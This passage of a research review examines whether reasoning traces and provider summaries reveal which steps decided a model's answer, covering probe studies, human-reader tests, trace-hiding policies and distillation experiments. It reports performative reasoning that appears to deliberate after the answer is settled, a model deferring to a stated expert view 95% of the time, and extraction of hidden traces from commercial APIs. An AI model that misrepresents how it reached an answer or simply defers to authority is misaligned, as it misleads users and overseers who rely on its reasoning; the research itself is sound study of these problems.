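Nikankin and colleagues next trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. They labelled a step important if it was in the activation-guided core, and removable if the first round had discarded it. Each probe is a small two-layer network that takes as input the activations from all the model's layers, averaged over the words of the step.

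The probes were right at least 80% of the time for every model on both question sets, compared with 50% for guessing. A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so the probes can make this prediction before the model writes the later steps.

The search that produced the labels used the model's internal values, so the probe might have learned only to imitate that search. The researchers therefore trained new probes on labels from the random method, and these were still right 75% to 83% of the time. This also partly answers the worry that random deletion keeps a different kind of step in each core, since the probes would then have had nothing consistent to learn.

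Accuracy will probably be lower in practice, for two reasons. First, Nikankin and colleagues did not have the probes classify steps that survived the first round but not the second, which made up 40% to 53% of the prefix. They left these out because importance is a matter of degree and they wanted clear examples, but a summariser has to decide about every step. Second, they assigned steps to training or testing individually, so steps from the same trace could be in both groups.

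The probes picked up more than obvious features of the text. A step's position, length, amount of arithmetic and use of phrases such as "double check" predicted its importance much less well than the probes did, even in combination. The removable steps included "Let's analyze region", which looks like padding, but also a complete factorisation of x⁴ + 1/4. Attempts to sort the core steps by their function were inconclusive. A rule such as "keep the plans", which the rollout experiments might suggest, would probably not recover these cores.

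### What a summariser could get from the text

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro individual steps and asked whether each could be removed. It was right at most about 60% of the time, even when it could read the question and the whole trace, including later steps that the probe was not given.

That is discouraging for a provider whose summariser is a language model following a written instruction. The summariser might keep steps the reasoning model didn't need and drop some that it did, and nothing in the wording would reveal the mistake.

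But the comparison understates how much information the text contains. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of labelled steps but gave Gemini only a written definition, which differed from the test used to label the steps. Under that definition, a step is essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it. A factorisation can meet this definition even when the model would reach the answer without it. The researchers also trained ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, on the text of the steps and their labels. It did better when it could read the surrounding context, but still performed worse than the probes.

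The most useful result for summaries comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who gave one model's trace to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps the first model needed. The second model had only the text, yet the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the first model's own activations. The question and the trace must therefore contain most of the information about which steps were needed, although a model asked to identify those steps doesn't do it well.

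A provider could in principle attach a similar probe to its summariser. It would first need labels from many deletion experiments on the hidden traces, and each summariser would probably need its own probe. When the researchers translated one model's activations into another's format and reused the existing probe, it was 50% to 70% accurate. All of this work uses mathematics problems, where software can check whether the remaining steps give the right answer. Labelling the steps behind a piece of advice would be much harder.

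### Answers that a probe can read early

Activations can also show which answer a trace will reach. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from only the beginning of its trace. The study used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions.

One method uses a probe that reads the activations on all the words so far and learns which words to give most weight. On MMLU, this probe correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a probe that read one word at a time. A second method forces the model to give an answer. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash monitors the text so far and predicts which option the model will choose. It must not solve the question itself, and it should give no prediction if the text doesn't yet favour an option.

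Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer gives the final answer well before the monitor can infer it from the text. They quantify this by measuring how quickly each method's accuracy rises over the trace and taking the difference between the two rates.

| Model and question set | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
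| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe was already accurate when DeepSeek-R1 began to reason, and the monitor's accuracy caught up over the course of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. This pattern fits Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors carry through to the answer more often on harder questions.

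The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. The rate can also be near zero even when the text doesn't reveal everything. If the probe stayed 30 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout, the two would improve equally quickly and the rate would be zero.

Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern with model size. On the same MMLU questions, the accuracy of a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while a probe on the full-sized model was highly accurate almost immediately. If that trend continues, readers may learn little from the traces of current leading models about how those models answer routine questions.

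One of the paper's examples is a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The trace then mentioned a need to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability of B barely changed. A summary might report that the model compared the options and settled on B. This would describe the text accurately but, like the full trace, would wrongly suggest that the comparison led to the choice.

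### Whether the later text is idle

Even if a probe can decode the answer early in a trace, later steps may still affect the answer, because the probe may be detecting something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model names an option, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name, so the probe may be detecting the next word.

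To separate the two, they gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and examined its internal activity just before its written reasoning first named a wrong one. They trained one probe to predict the option the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer. The probe for the next option was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% from guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The final answer was readable 85.7% of the time one token before Qwen3.5-4B stated it, but only 18.2% of the time 16 tokens before.

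This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a model has decided, but it probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using a probe that used the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option. Forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, were also accurate from the start in Boppana and colleagues' experiment. On easy questions, the model apparently would have given the same answer if it had stopped immediately.

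Further reasoning can still change the answer. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. As the model worked through the options, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be correct in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the trace included the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

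In GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME 2025, Scalena and colleagues found the sentence that raised the model's confidence most, changed some of the numbers after it, and forced an answer. The model kept its original answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of those numbers, and in 72% when they changed half. When they instead cut the trace at the same sentence and changed the numbers up to that point, the model kept its answer in 61% and 27% of runs, respectively.

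The later text evidently matters less than the earlier text, but heavy damage to the later numbers still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so it does affect the answer. The damage probably altered some restatements of the answer as well, so the model may have copied a wrong number. Later checks can therefore have little effect when they agree with the earlier work but a large effect when they disagree with it. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling this text useless, since it might help with follow-up questions or with the model's confidence, which a forced answer doesn't measure.

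Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question in explaining how much of a trace comes after the answer has settled, but Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the question set, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded any question that the model could answer without reasoning, and such questions probably account for much of the early certainty on MMLU.

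### Backtracking and internal confidence

A trace would be especially misleading if it included "wait" while the model's internal confidence never changed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout.

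These confident traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Changes of course were about twice as common when the model was internally less certain, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, but that is too strong for a two-to-one difference, since even at the 0.020 rate a confident trace of 100 steps would contain two on average.

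It is even less clear whether the model backtracks at the moment its answer changes. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large change in the probe's prediction as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, the order of the two events seemed to differ for GPT-OSS-120B, and the results changed with the window size and the threshold for a large change. A summariser can reasonably treat frequent backtracking as a sign that the model was unsure, but a particular "wait" may not mark the moment when the answer changed.

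### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached a set confidence level and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. In the abstract, they report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The best threshold evidently depends on the questions.

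Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 to recognise whether the model had no answer yet, a passing guess or its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping after five consecutive "final answer" readings kept 98% of the full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles the probe was not trained on, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

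Using the same probe for summaries would carry less risk. The model could finish its trace as usual, and the summariser could note roughly where the answer settled and whether it changed afterwards. For all three models, the probe usually detected the final answer within two sentences of the right one, although on MATH-500 it missed the final answer in a quarter of Gemma's traces. Such a summary could show whether the model worked out its answer during the trace or already had it, which the text of the trace often doesn't reveal.

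## Whether people and language models can pick out the steps that mattered

A typical summariser works only from the text of the trace, so the case for summaries depends on whether a careful person or model can tell from that text which steps affected the answer. If they can't, a summary may omit those steps and still look complete, and a user who never sees the trace can't notice the omission.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when Nikankin and colleagues asked it to pick out removable steps, with an accuracy of at most about 60%. Other researchers have tested people, as well as language models trained for the task.

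### A multiple-choice test for human readers

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. All three also co-wrote *State over Tokens*.

The researchers used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote for 15 GSM8K problems, all of which both models solved. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the deletion could make a difference. A language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as influence and 8 or higher as no influence, and left out the cases in between.

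Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw the start of the sentence the model wrote in place of the target when the influential sentence was missing. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions, and the highest scorers received bonuses.

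Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The most popular answer was right on 40% of the questions. Random choices would have less than a 2% chance of doing that well, so the group picked up something that most individuals missed. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was also right only 40% of the time, so stronger agreement did not indicate a more accurate answer.

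Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that readers of those traces consistently looked for the wrong thing. A background in science or engineering, familiarity with reasoning traces, and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

### Why "let me break this down" was the right answer

In one published question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

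- A, an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the problem that includes the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D, "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because only B mentions the 60 metres. The model didn't need B because it could still read the 60 metres in the question. When the researchers deleted C, the model wrote "So first, maybe I should find" instead, which looks like the start of a calculation. C had apparently led the model to list the facts one at a time.

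Another question is about the price of 16 glasses, where every second glass costs 60% of the full $5. The model worked out the total and wrote "Wait, is that right?" This check depended on the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model began to state its conclusion instead of questioning it. Most participants thought the check depended on the calculation of the discounted price. A summariser would probably cut "Okay, let's see" first.

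A third question shows how repetition can mislead a reader. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. The most popular choice was an early sentence containing the "four times" fact, but the trace repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting the early sentence changed nothing. The correct answer was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep. Participants who chose the early sentence understood the arithmetic and picked a fact it requires, but the task was to find the sentence whose deletion would change the model's next sentence.

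### What the test implies for summaries

Levy and colleagues conclude that people and models use the same text in very different ways. Their examples support that conclusion, but it is less certain that it extends to summaries.

The test measures influence on a later sentence, not on the answer. A model that solves such problems easily would almost certainly have reached the correct answer, 540 metres a week, whether or not it first wrote "Let me break this down." That step therefore probably didn't affect the answer, and a summary could omit it without misleading anyone about where the answer came from. People might do better at finding the steps that do change the answer.

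The measure can also make a tiny influence look large. If two openings are nearly tied, a deletion can change which is more probable, and a model that always takes its most probable token can then write a completely different sentence. That may be why deleting "Okay, let's see" changed whether the model checked its work. Deletion is also less reliable on easy problems, since Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that edits to the text exaggerate a model's reliance on a step, and do so most on the easiest items.

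Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people a task closer to a summariser's. They showed them worked answers from GPT-5 in six formats, averaging about four steps, and asked which step most directly led to the final answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers did not measure which step had the most effect, so we can't tell which participants were right. Several steps in a short derivation may also be equally reasonable choices. Still, if readers can't agree on the key step out of about four, an instruction to "keep the key steps" leaves much to the summariser's judgment.

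### The advantage of a step

Du and colleagues measure a step's effect on the answer itself and then test whether language models can recover it from the text. They borrow the measure from reinforcement learning, where the *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. For a reasoning step,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model, continuing from s, ends at the same final answer as the original trace. Q(s, a) is the same chance once the step is in place. For the correction in the theatre trace, the advantage is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

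Predictable steps such as the theatre multiplication score so low because the comparison includes the rollouts in which the model writes the same step again. Suppose the model writes "14 × 12 = 168" in 95% of rollouts, always ends at 120 after writing it, and never ends at 120 otherwise. Then V is 0.95, Q is 1, and the advantage is only 0.05. Du and colleagues prove that dividing the advantage by the chance of writing a different step gives the step's gain over the alternatives. Here that gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, the largest possible.

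The researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets, ranging from GSM8K to recent AIME competitions. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote ten responses to every problem with long-reasoning mode off. The researchers also ran the smallest model with that mode on for three of the sets. They sampled 50 rollouts at every step.

Comparing two sets of 50 rollouts can miss differences smaller than about 28 percentage points, so Du and colleagues look for lasting changes. They fit a staircase-shaped curve to the whole series of estimates, which pools the rollouts from all the steps on each level. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump there exceeds 10 points and they can attribute the jump to that step alone. When they split the rollouts in half, 97% to 99% of the steps they identified from one half also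 met these criteria in the other, so these labels are quite reliable.

About 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential, and about 0.5% with long reasoning switched on. Without long reasoning, the steps most likely to be consequential were expressions of doubt and self-checks in correct responses, and the statement of the final answer in incorrect responses. This suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

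The 2% figure is a strict count, so some of the other 98% of steps may also have affected the answer. The procedure discards about a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps because it can't assign them to a single step. When a change builds up over several steps, the procedure often attributes it to just one of them. When the long-reasoning model got a problem wrong, its chance of giving that wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of responses, while a single step accounted for most of the rise in 24%. When the rise was gradual, a summary would have to describe the change across several steps, since no single step would explain the mistake.

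Some responses have no consequential step. Du and colleagues gave the long-reasoning model 100 real-life moral dilemmas, with and without a sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. Including the sentence reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. The model went along with the expert 95% of the time, often in a trace that discussed both sides at length. A summariser that always picked out a "key consideration" would wrongly imply that a trace with no consequential step had one.

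### How well language models find these steps

Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, as readers. The models served as judges, following a written instruction to estimate each step's advantage, and as critics, after training on measured examples from five of the problem sets. The researchers tested both on held-out responses from those sets and on AMC 23, a competition set not used to train the critics.

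Because so few steps are consequential, a reader that labeled every step inconsequential would be right 98% of the time. The researchers therefore had each reader rank the steps and calculated the area under its precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged steps that are truly consequential, averaged as the reader flags more steps from the top of its ranking down. Random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect reader would score only about 0.6, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts.

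The best judge scored 0.065 on the held-out responses. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

| Critics on held-out responses | Incorrect answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under precision–recall curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Truly consequential among the top 0.5% of steps | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Highest share the labels allow | about 61% | 72% |

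A critic's most confident choices were about as good as the labels allow when the answer was wrong, but at least five out of six were mistaken when the answer was right. The smallest critic did about as well as the largest, so a bigger summariser may not solve the problem. The gap between right and wrong answers also appeared for the eight-billion-parameter model's responses and for the long-reasoning traces.

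One likely reason is that the text contains only the path the model took, while the advantage also depends on the paths it might have taken. Readers of the theatre trace can see that step 6 corrects a mistake, but the step's importance depends on how often the model would otherwise have finished with 116, which the trace doesn't show.

This seems to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a second model's activations, computed from the text alone, predict important steps about 80% of the time. The two tests differ in what they count as important, since a step that can't be deleted may not have raised the model's chances. They also differ in how rare important steps are. Nikankin and colleagues used equal numbers of important and removable steps. If only 2% of steps were important, and a classifier were right 80% of the time about both kinds, just 8% of the steps it flagged would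 be important.

### Right answers, wrong answers and users who can't tell

Finding the decisive step in a wrong response may be easier because mistakes stand out. Du and colleagues also suggest another possible reason, which is that this step is often the statement of the answer, and a critic can learn to recognise that by its form. Flagging that step gives users no new information, because they see the answer anyway.

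The result for wrong answers looks weaker still under a second version of the measure, which uses the chance of reaching the correct answer instead of the trace's own answer. The two versions differ only for incorrect responses. Here, the critics' lead over random ranking was no greater for incorrect responses than for correct ones. So a trained critic can often find where the model settled on a particular wrong answer, but it is much worse at finding where the model lost its chance of the right one, which is usually what someone trying to understand a failure would want to know.

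Users generally don't know whether the answer is right, which is often why they are reading the summary. Suppose a summariser highlights one step in each of 100 responses, 80 of them correct, and is as accurate as the critics in the table. About 10 of the highlights in the correct responses would be consequential, along with about 11 of those in the incorrect ones, and nothing would show the user which 21 these were. If 95 of the responses were correct, only about 14 highlights would be consequential. These estimates are generous, because the critics achieved that accuracy only on their most confident 0.5% of choices, which is fewer than one step per response in most of these traces.

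The critics also saw the problem's correct answer, which a summariser lacks, so they could check whether the response was right. Without it, they might do worse on wrong answers.

A user might still learn something from a highlighted step that didn't change the model's chances, such as a clear statement of the method. But a label such as "the key step" would overstate how well the summariser can identify the steps that mattered.

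### Whether a model can notice what is missing

A provider could have another model check the summary against the problem and send it back if something important was missing. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well models judge whether reasoning is complete. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of each. Three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, rated the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4.

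With 70% of the middle steps removed, the models' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because that reference score also comes from a model. But the ratings were only 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than with 10% of the steps removed, so the models evidently overlooked a lot. Mittal and Arike suggest that the models assumed a text was complete because it read smoothly. Summaries nearly always read smoothly, so a checker would probably need the original trace as well.

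The same models were better at noticing errors, though not at locating them. When one step in the full solution no longer followed from the others, they reported a problem 88% to 94% of the time but named the right step only 56% to 68% of the time. They also reported a problem in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. All three models are much less capable than current ones, which may do better on both tasks.

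### Training, tools and harder problems

Training on measured examples clearly helps language models pick out the steps that mattered. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter critic scored about four times as high overall as the best untrained judge, a far larger model. A provider could run rollouts on a sample of its hidden traces and train its summariser on the results, although the scores on correct answers suggest that this would only partly solve the problem.

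The people in these studies received no comparable training. Levy and colleagues' participants did not improve significantly over the 50 questions, so practice alone seems to help little. People who studied many examples with the measured answers might learn, for instance, to discount facts that the trace repeats or that the model can read in the question. The sheep and sprint examples suggest that such rules would sometimes work, but it is harder to imagine a rule that predicts the effect of "Okay, let's see."

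Better displays help people find mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the wrong step 66% of the time in ordinary step-by-step text and 85% of the time in an interactive graph. But plain numbered steps, one of the formats Lim and colleagues tested, also worked well, with participants locating a planted error 95.5% of the time. These rates are much higher than the 29% in Levy and colleagues' test, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. A reader can find an error by checking each step against the problem, while judging a step's influence requires knowing what the model would have done otherwise.

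Participants in Lim and colleagues' study did not agree more on the key step when the reasoning was more structured. Agreement was 0.30 for plain step-by-step text, 0.26 when the model wrote a plan first, 0.19 when it divided the problem into smaller ones, and 0.11 when it followed a general template. Headings and plans help readers see how the text is organised, but not which part decided the answer. To show users which steps influenced the answer, a display would probably have to include measurements from rollouts.

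The evidence on harder problems is mixed. *Graphionale* (2026) reports that drawing a model's reasoning as a graph helped people correct its errors on hard verbal questions but not on easy ones, and made them worse at correcting errors on visual puzzles. That study also measured finding errors, not identifying influential steps. On influence, Du and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter critic scored 0.25 to 0.30 on the competition problems and only about 0.10 on GSM8K and MATH-500, but competition problems also have more consequential steps and more wrong answers, both of which raise the score. When the researchers instead measured the chance of reaching the correct answer, the order reversed and the critics did best on GSM8K. On hard problems, a reader may therefore find it easier to see where the model settled on its answer, but not where it found or lost the correct one.

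## What providers show users and how summaries compare with hidden traces

The people and models in those tests could read the reasoning they were judging, but most users of commercial models can't. What users see depends on the company, the model, and sometimes a setting that only a developer can change.

### From o1 to omitted reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included full traces for several difficult problems, but users got only a model-generated summary. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and, to make up for some of them, trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

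In January 2025, by contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed users R1's whole trace in its chat app. It also released the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone with enough computing power could run R1 and record everything it wrote. This is a large part of why so many experiments on traces use R1 or smaller models distilled from it.

Anthropic at first showed full reasoning traces, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May. Anthropic's October 2025 developer guide, *Extended thinking*, covered both and warned that they behaved differently. Google also showed the raw reasoning of its early thinking models before switching to summaries in 2025.

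Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first Claude models to omit even the summary of their reasoning by default from the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. On 16 April, in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, Willison (2026) announced that a plug-in for using Claude from the command line now supported Opus 4.7 and had a new option for displaying the model's thinking.

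### What users can see now

| Model and how people use it | What they can see of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models, in its apps | A summary |
| OpenAI's closed models, through the API | A summary, if the developer requests one |
| Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, through the API | A summary by default |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and all later Claude models, through the API | Nothing by default, or a summary if the developer requests one |
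| Google's Gemini models, through the API | A summary or nothing |
| Open-weight models that people run themselves | The full trace |

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped returning raw reasoning as readable text. Whether a user can read the full trace now depends mostly on whether the model's weights are public. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Google's Gemma models have public weights, as DeepSeek's do, so anyone who runs them can read their traces.

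OpenAI and Anthropic both use a separate model to write the summary. According to Panfilov and colleagues, this model is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says that the reasoning model never receives the summary. When a conversation continues, the software restores the full reasoning, so a mistake in the summary can mislead the user but can't affect the model's later answers.

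Anthropic also states that summaries "preserve the key ideas" of the reasoning and that users can read them as they arrive, with little added delay. Summarising this early makes it harder to preserve the key ideas, because a summariser that starts before the trace is finished has to describe some steps before it is clear whether the model will overturn them. In the theatre example, the summary might already have said that 116 seats were left when the model found that it had subtracted too many. The summariser could add the correction afterwards, but it couldn't determine at the start which steps deserved the most space.

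Omitting the reasoning lets the answer start sooner, which Anthropic gives as the main benefit of this setting. Developers still pay for every token of the full trace, whether they see a summary or nothing. Asking for the reasoning in the answer may not get around the setting, since Anthropic warns that several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse.

A third setting, in a test version since August 2026, returns short progress updates that some models write between tool uses. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a program never refreshes an expired login token and that it will make an edit to fix this. Someone supervising a long coding task might find these updates more useful than a summary of the reasoning, but they describe what the model found and what it will do next and leave out most of how it decided.

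### Reasons for hiding the trace

In 2024, OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding full traces from users: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace. It argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies or suit its users. It didn't want to show people an unaligned trace.

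On this view, the provider applies its policies to the summary. In its December system card for o1, a report on safety testing, OpenAI (2024) said it had trained the summariser not to produce disallowed content. It tested the summariser on o1-preview with a standard set of requests the model should refuse. In 0.06% of cases, the summary contained disallowed content that the answer did not.

That result is reassuring about harmful additions, but the test didn't measure whether the summaries described the traces accurately. A summariser with this training should also remove disallowed material in the trace. On sensitive requests, then, a summary can differ from the trace because the provider intended it to, which matters for overseers as well as users.

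The concern about harmful content has some basis. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces from commercial models and found that the reasoning can include hazardous information even when the visible answer refuses the request. They also found private information in sessions that developers had shared publicly. Of 704 genuine private items, such as passwords and email addresses, 640 were visible in the session and 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning can still be a privacy risk, because people can't check it for secrets before they share a session.

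Readability has become a stronger reason to show summaries since 2024. The recovered traces from OpenAI's models often use obscure, repetitive and highly compressed language. In one, GPT-5 was looking for a fault in the code that starts a computer and wrote "Focus on marinade" and "Time to get intangible."

*Capable yet Parsimonious (2026)* found that GPT-6 Astra stated the same steps more briefly than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". In one algebra problem, Astra wrote "Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3."

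The last two words mean that a + b + c = 3. This follows only if b and c are different, which Astra didn't write in that line. A summariser has to expand such a trace into ordinary sentences as well as shorten it, and the shorter the trace, the more of the summary may be the summariser's own work. If it added "because b and c are different", the argument would be easier to follow, but the user couldn't tell whether the model had considered that condition or the summariser had supplied it.

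### Protecting models against distillation

The reason providers have emphasised most in 2026 for hiding full traces is distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's outputs and trains another model on them. The trace is especially useful for this because it contains working that the answer leaves out. OpenAI argued in its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that access to hidden reasoning helps others reproduce a model's capabilities.

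Providers present distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum is an industry body whose members have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the risk is plausible. A student model can learn to find software flaws from a teacher model's examples even if those examples include no refusals of dangerous requests.

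In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had apparently tried to distil its models. Anthropic counted at least 16 million exchanges of this kind, spread across more than 24,000 accounts. These figures cover all kinds of model output, so they don't show how much of the activity was aimed at hidden reasoning.

The line between misuse and normal practice is also disputed. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation a standard industry technique and its use on closed models a long-standing grey area. It notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the American institute Ai2 built its Olmo models partly with outputs from closed models.

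### What a student learns from summaries

If summaries kept everything useful in a trace, hiding the trace would do little to prevent distillation. OpenAI tested this and published the experiment on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported the details in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

A model of about GPT-6 Astra's ability carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model on the results, one using the summaries that users can see and the other using the full traces. Both copies then received a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests with the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

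| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with full traces did better in all four comparisons. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much capability others can copy, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

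But the advantage depended on how long the students could reason. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the student trained on full traces 13.6%. This may be because each student learned to write at the length of its examples, so the one trained on full traces ran out of tokens. Reinforcement learning also added 29 points to the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro, where training on summaries alone had produced almost no measurable gain.

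Other researchers have compared full and compressed traces using two teacher models and four students. The compressed traces contained 12% to 30% as many tokens, and students trained on them always did worse than students trained on the full traces. Students trained only on answers did worst. Compression therefore seems to keep much, but not all, of what a student can learn from a trace.

The distillation results are evidence that full traces contain more than summaries for a student model to learn from. They don't show what a user needs to understand one answer, or that the summaries omitted steps that affected the teacher's answers. For example, a student might learn when to check its own work from a check that only confirmed the teacher's answer and so had no effect on it. Kang, Deng and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on traces with more checks and the models'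 first answers improved.

A summary that kept the decisive steps would be better for users, but it would probably also be better training material for competitors. Bachmann and colleagues found that even a fifth of a strong model's worked solution could noticeably help weaker models. A provider worried about distillation therefore has some reason to keep its summaries vague, though these results don't show that any provider does so on purpose.

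Hiding the trace may not offer much protection. In March 2026, researchers reported that they could train student models on reasoning reconstructed from what a closed model shows, and that the method worked on a commercial model. In mathematics, science and coding, these student models consistently did better than those trained on the answers, with or without the provider's summaries.

This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the researchers compared their reconstructions with answers and summaries, not with the real traces, so full traces could still be the best material. The result means that the visible output reveals more than its length suggests, although some of the gain may come from knowledge that the reconstruction added.

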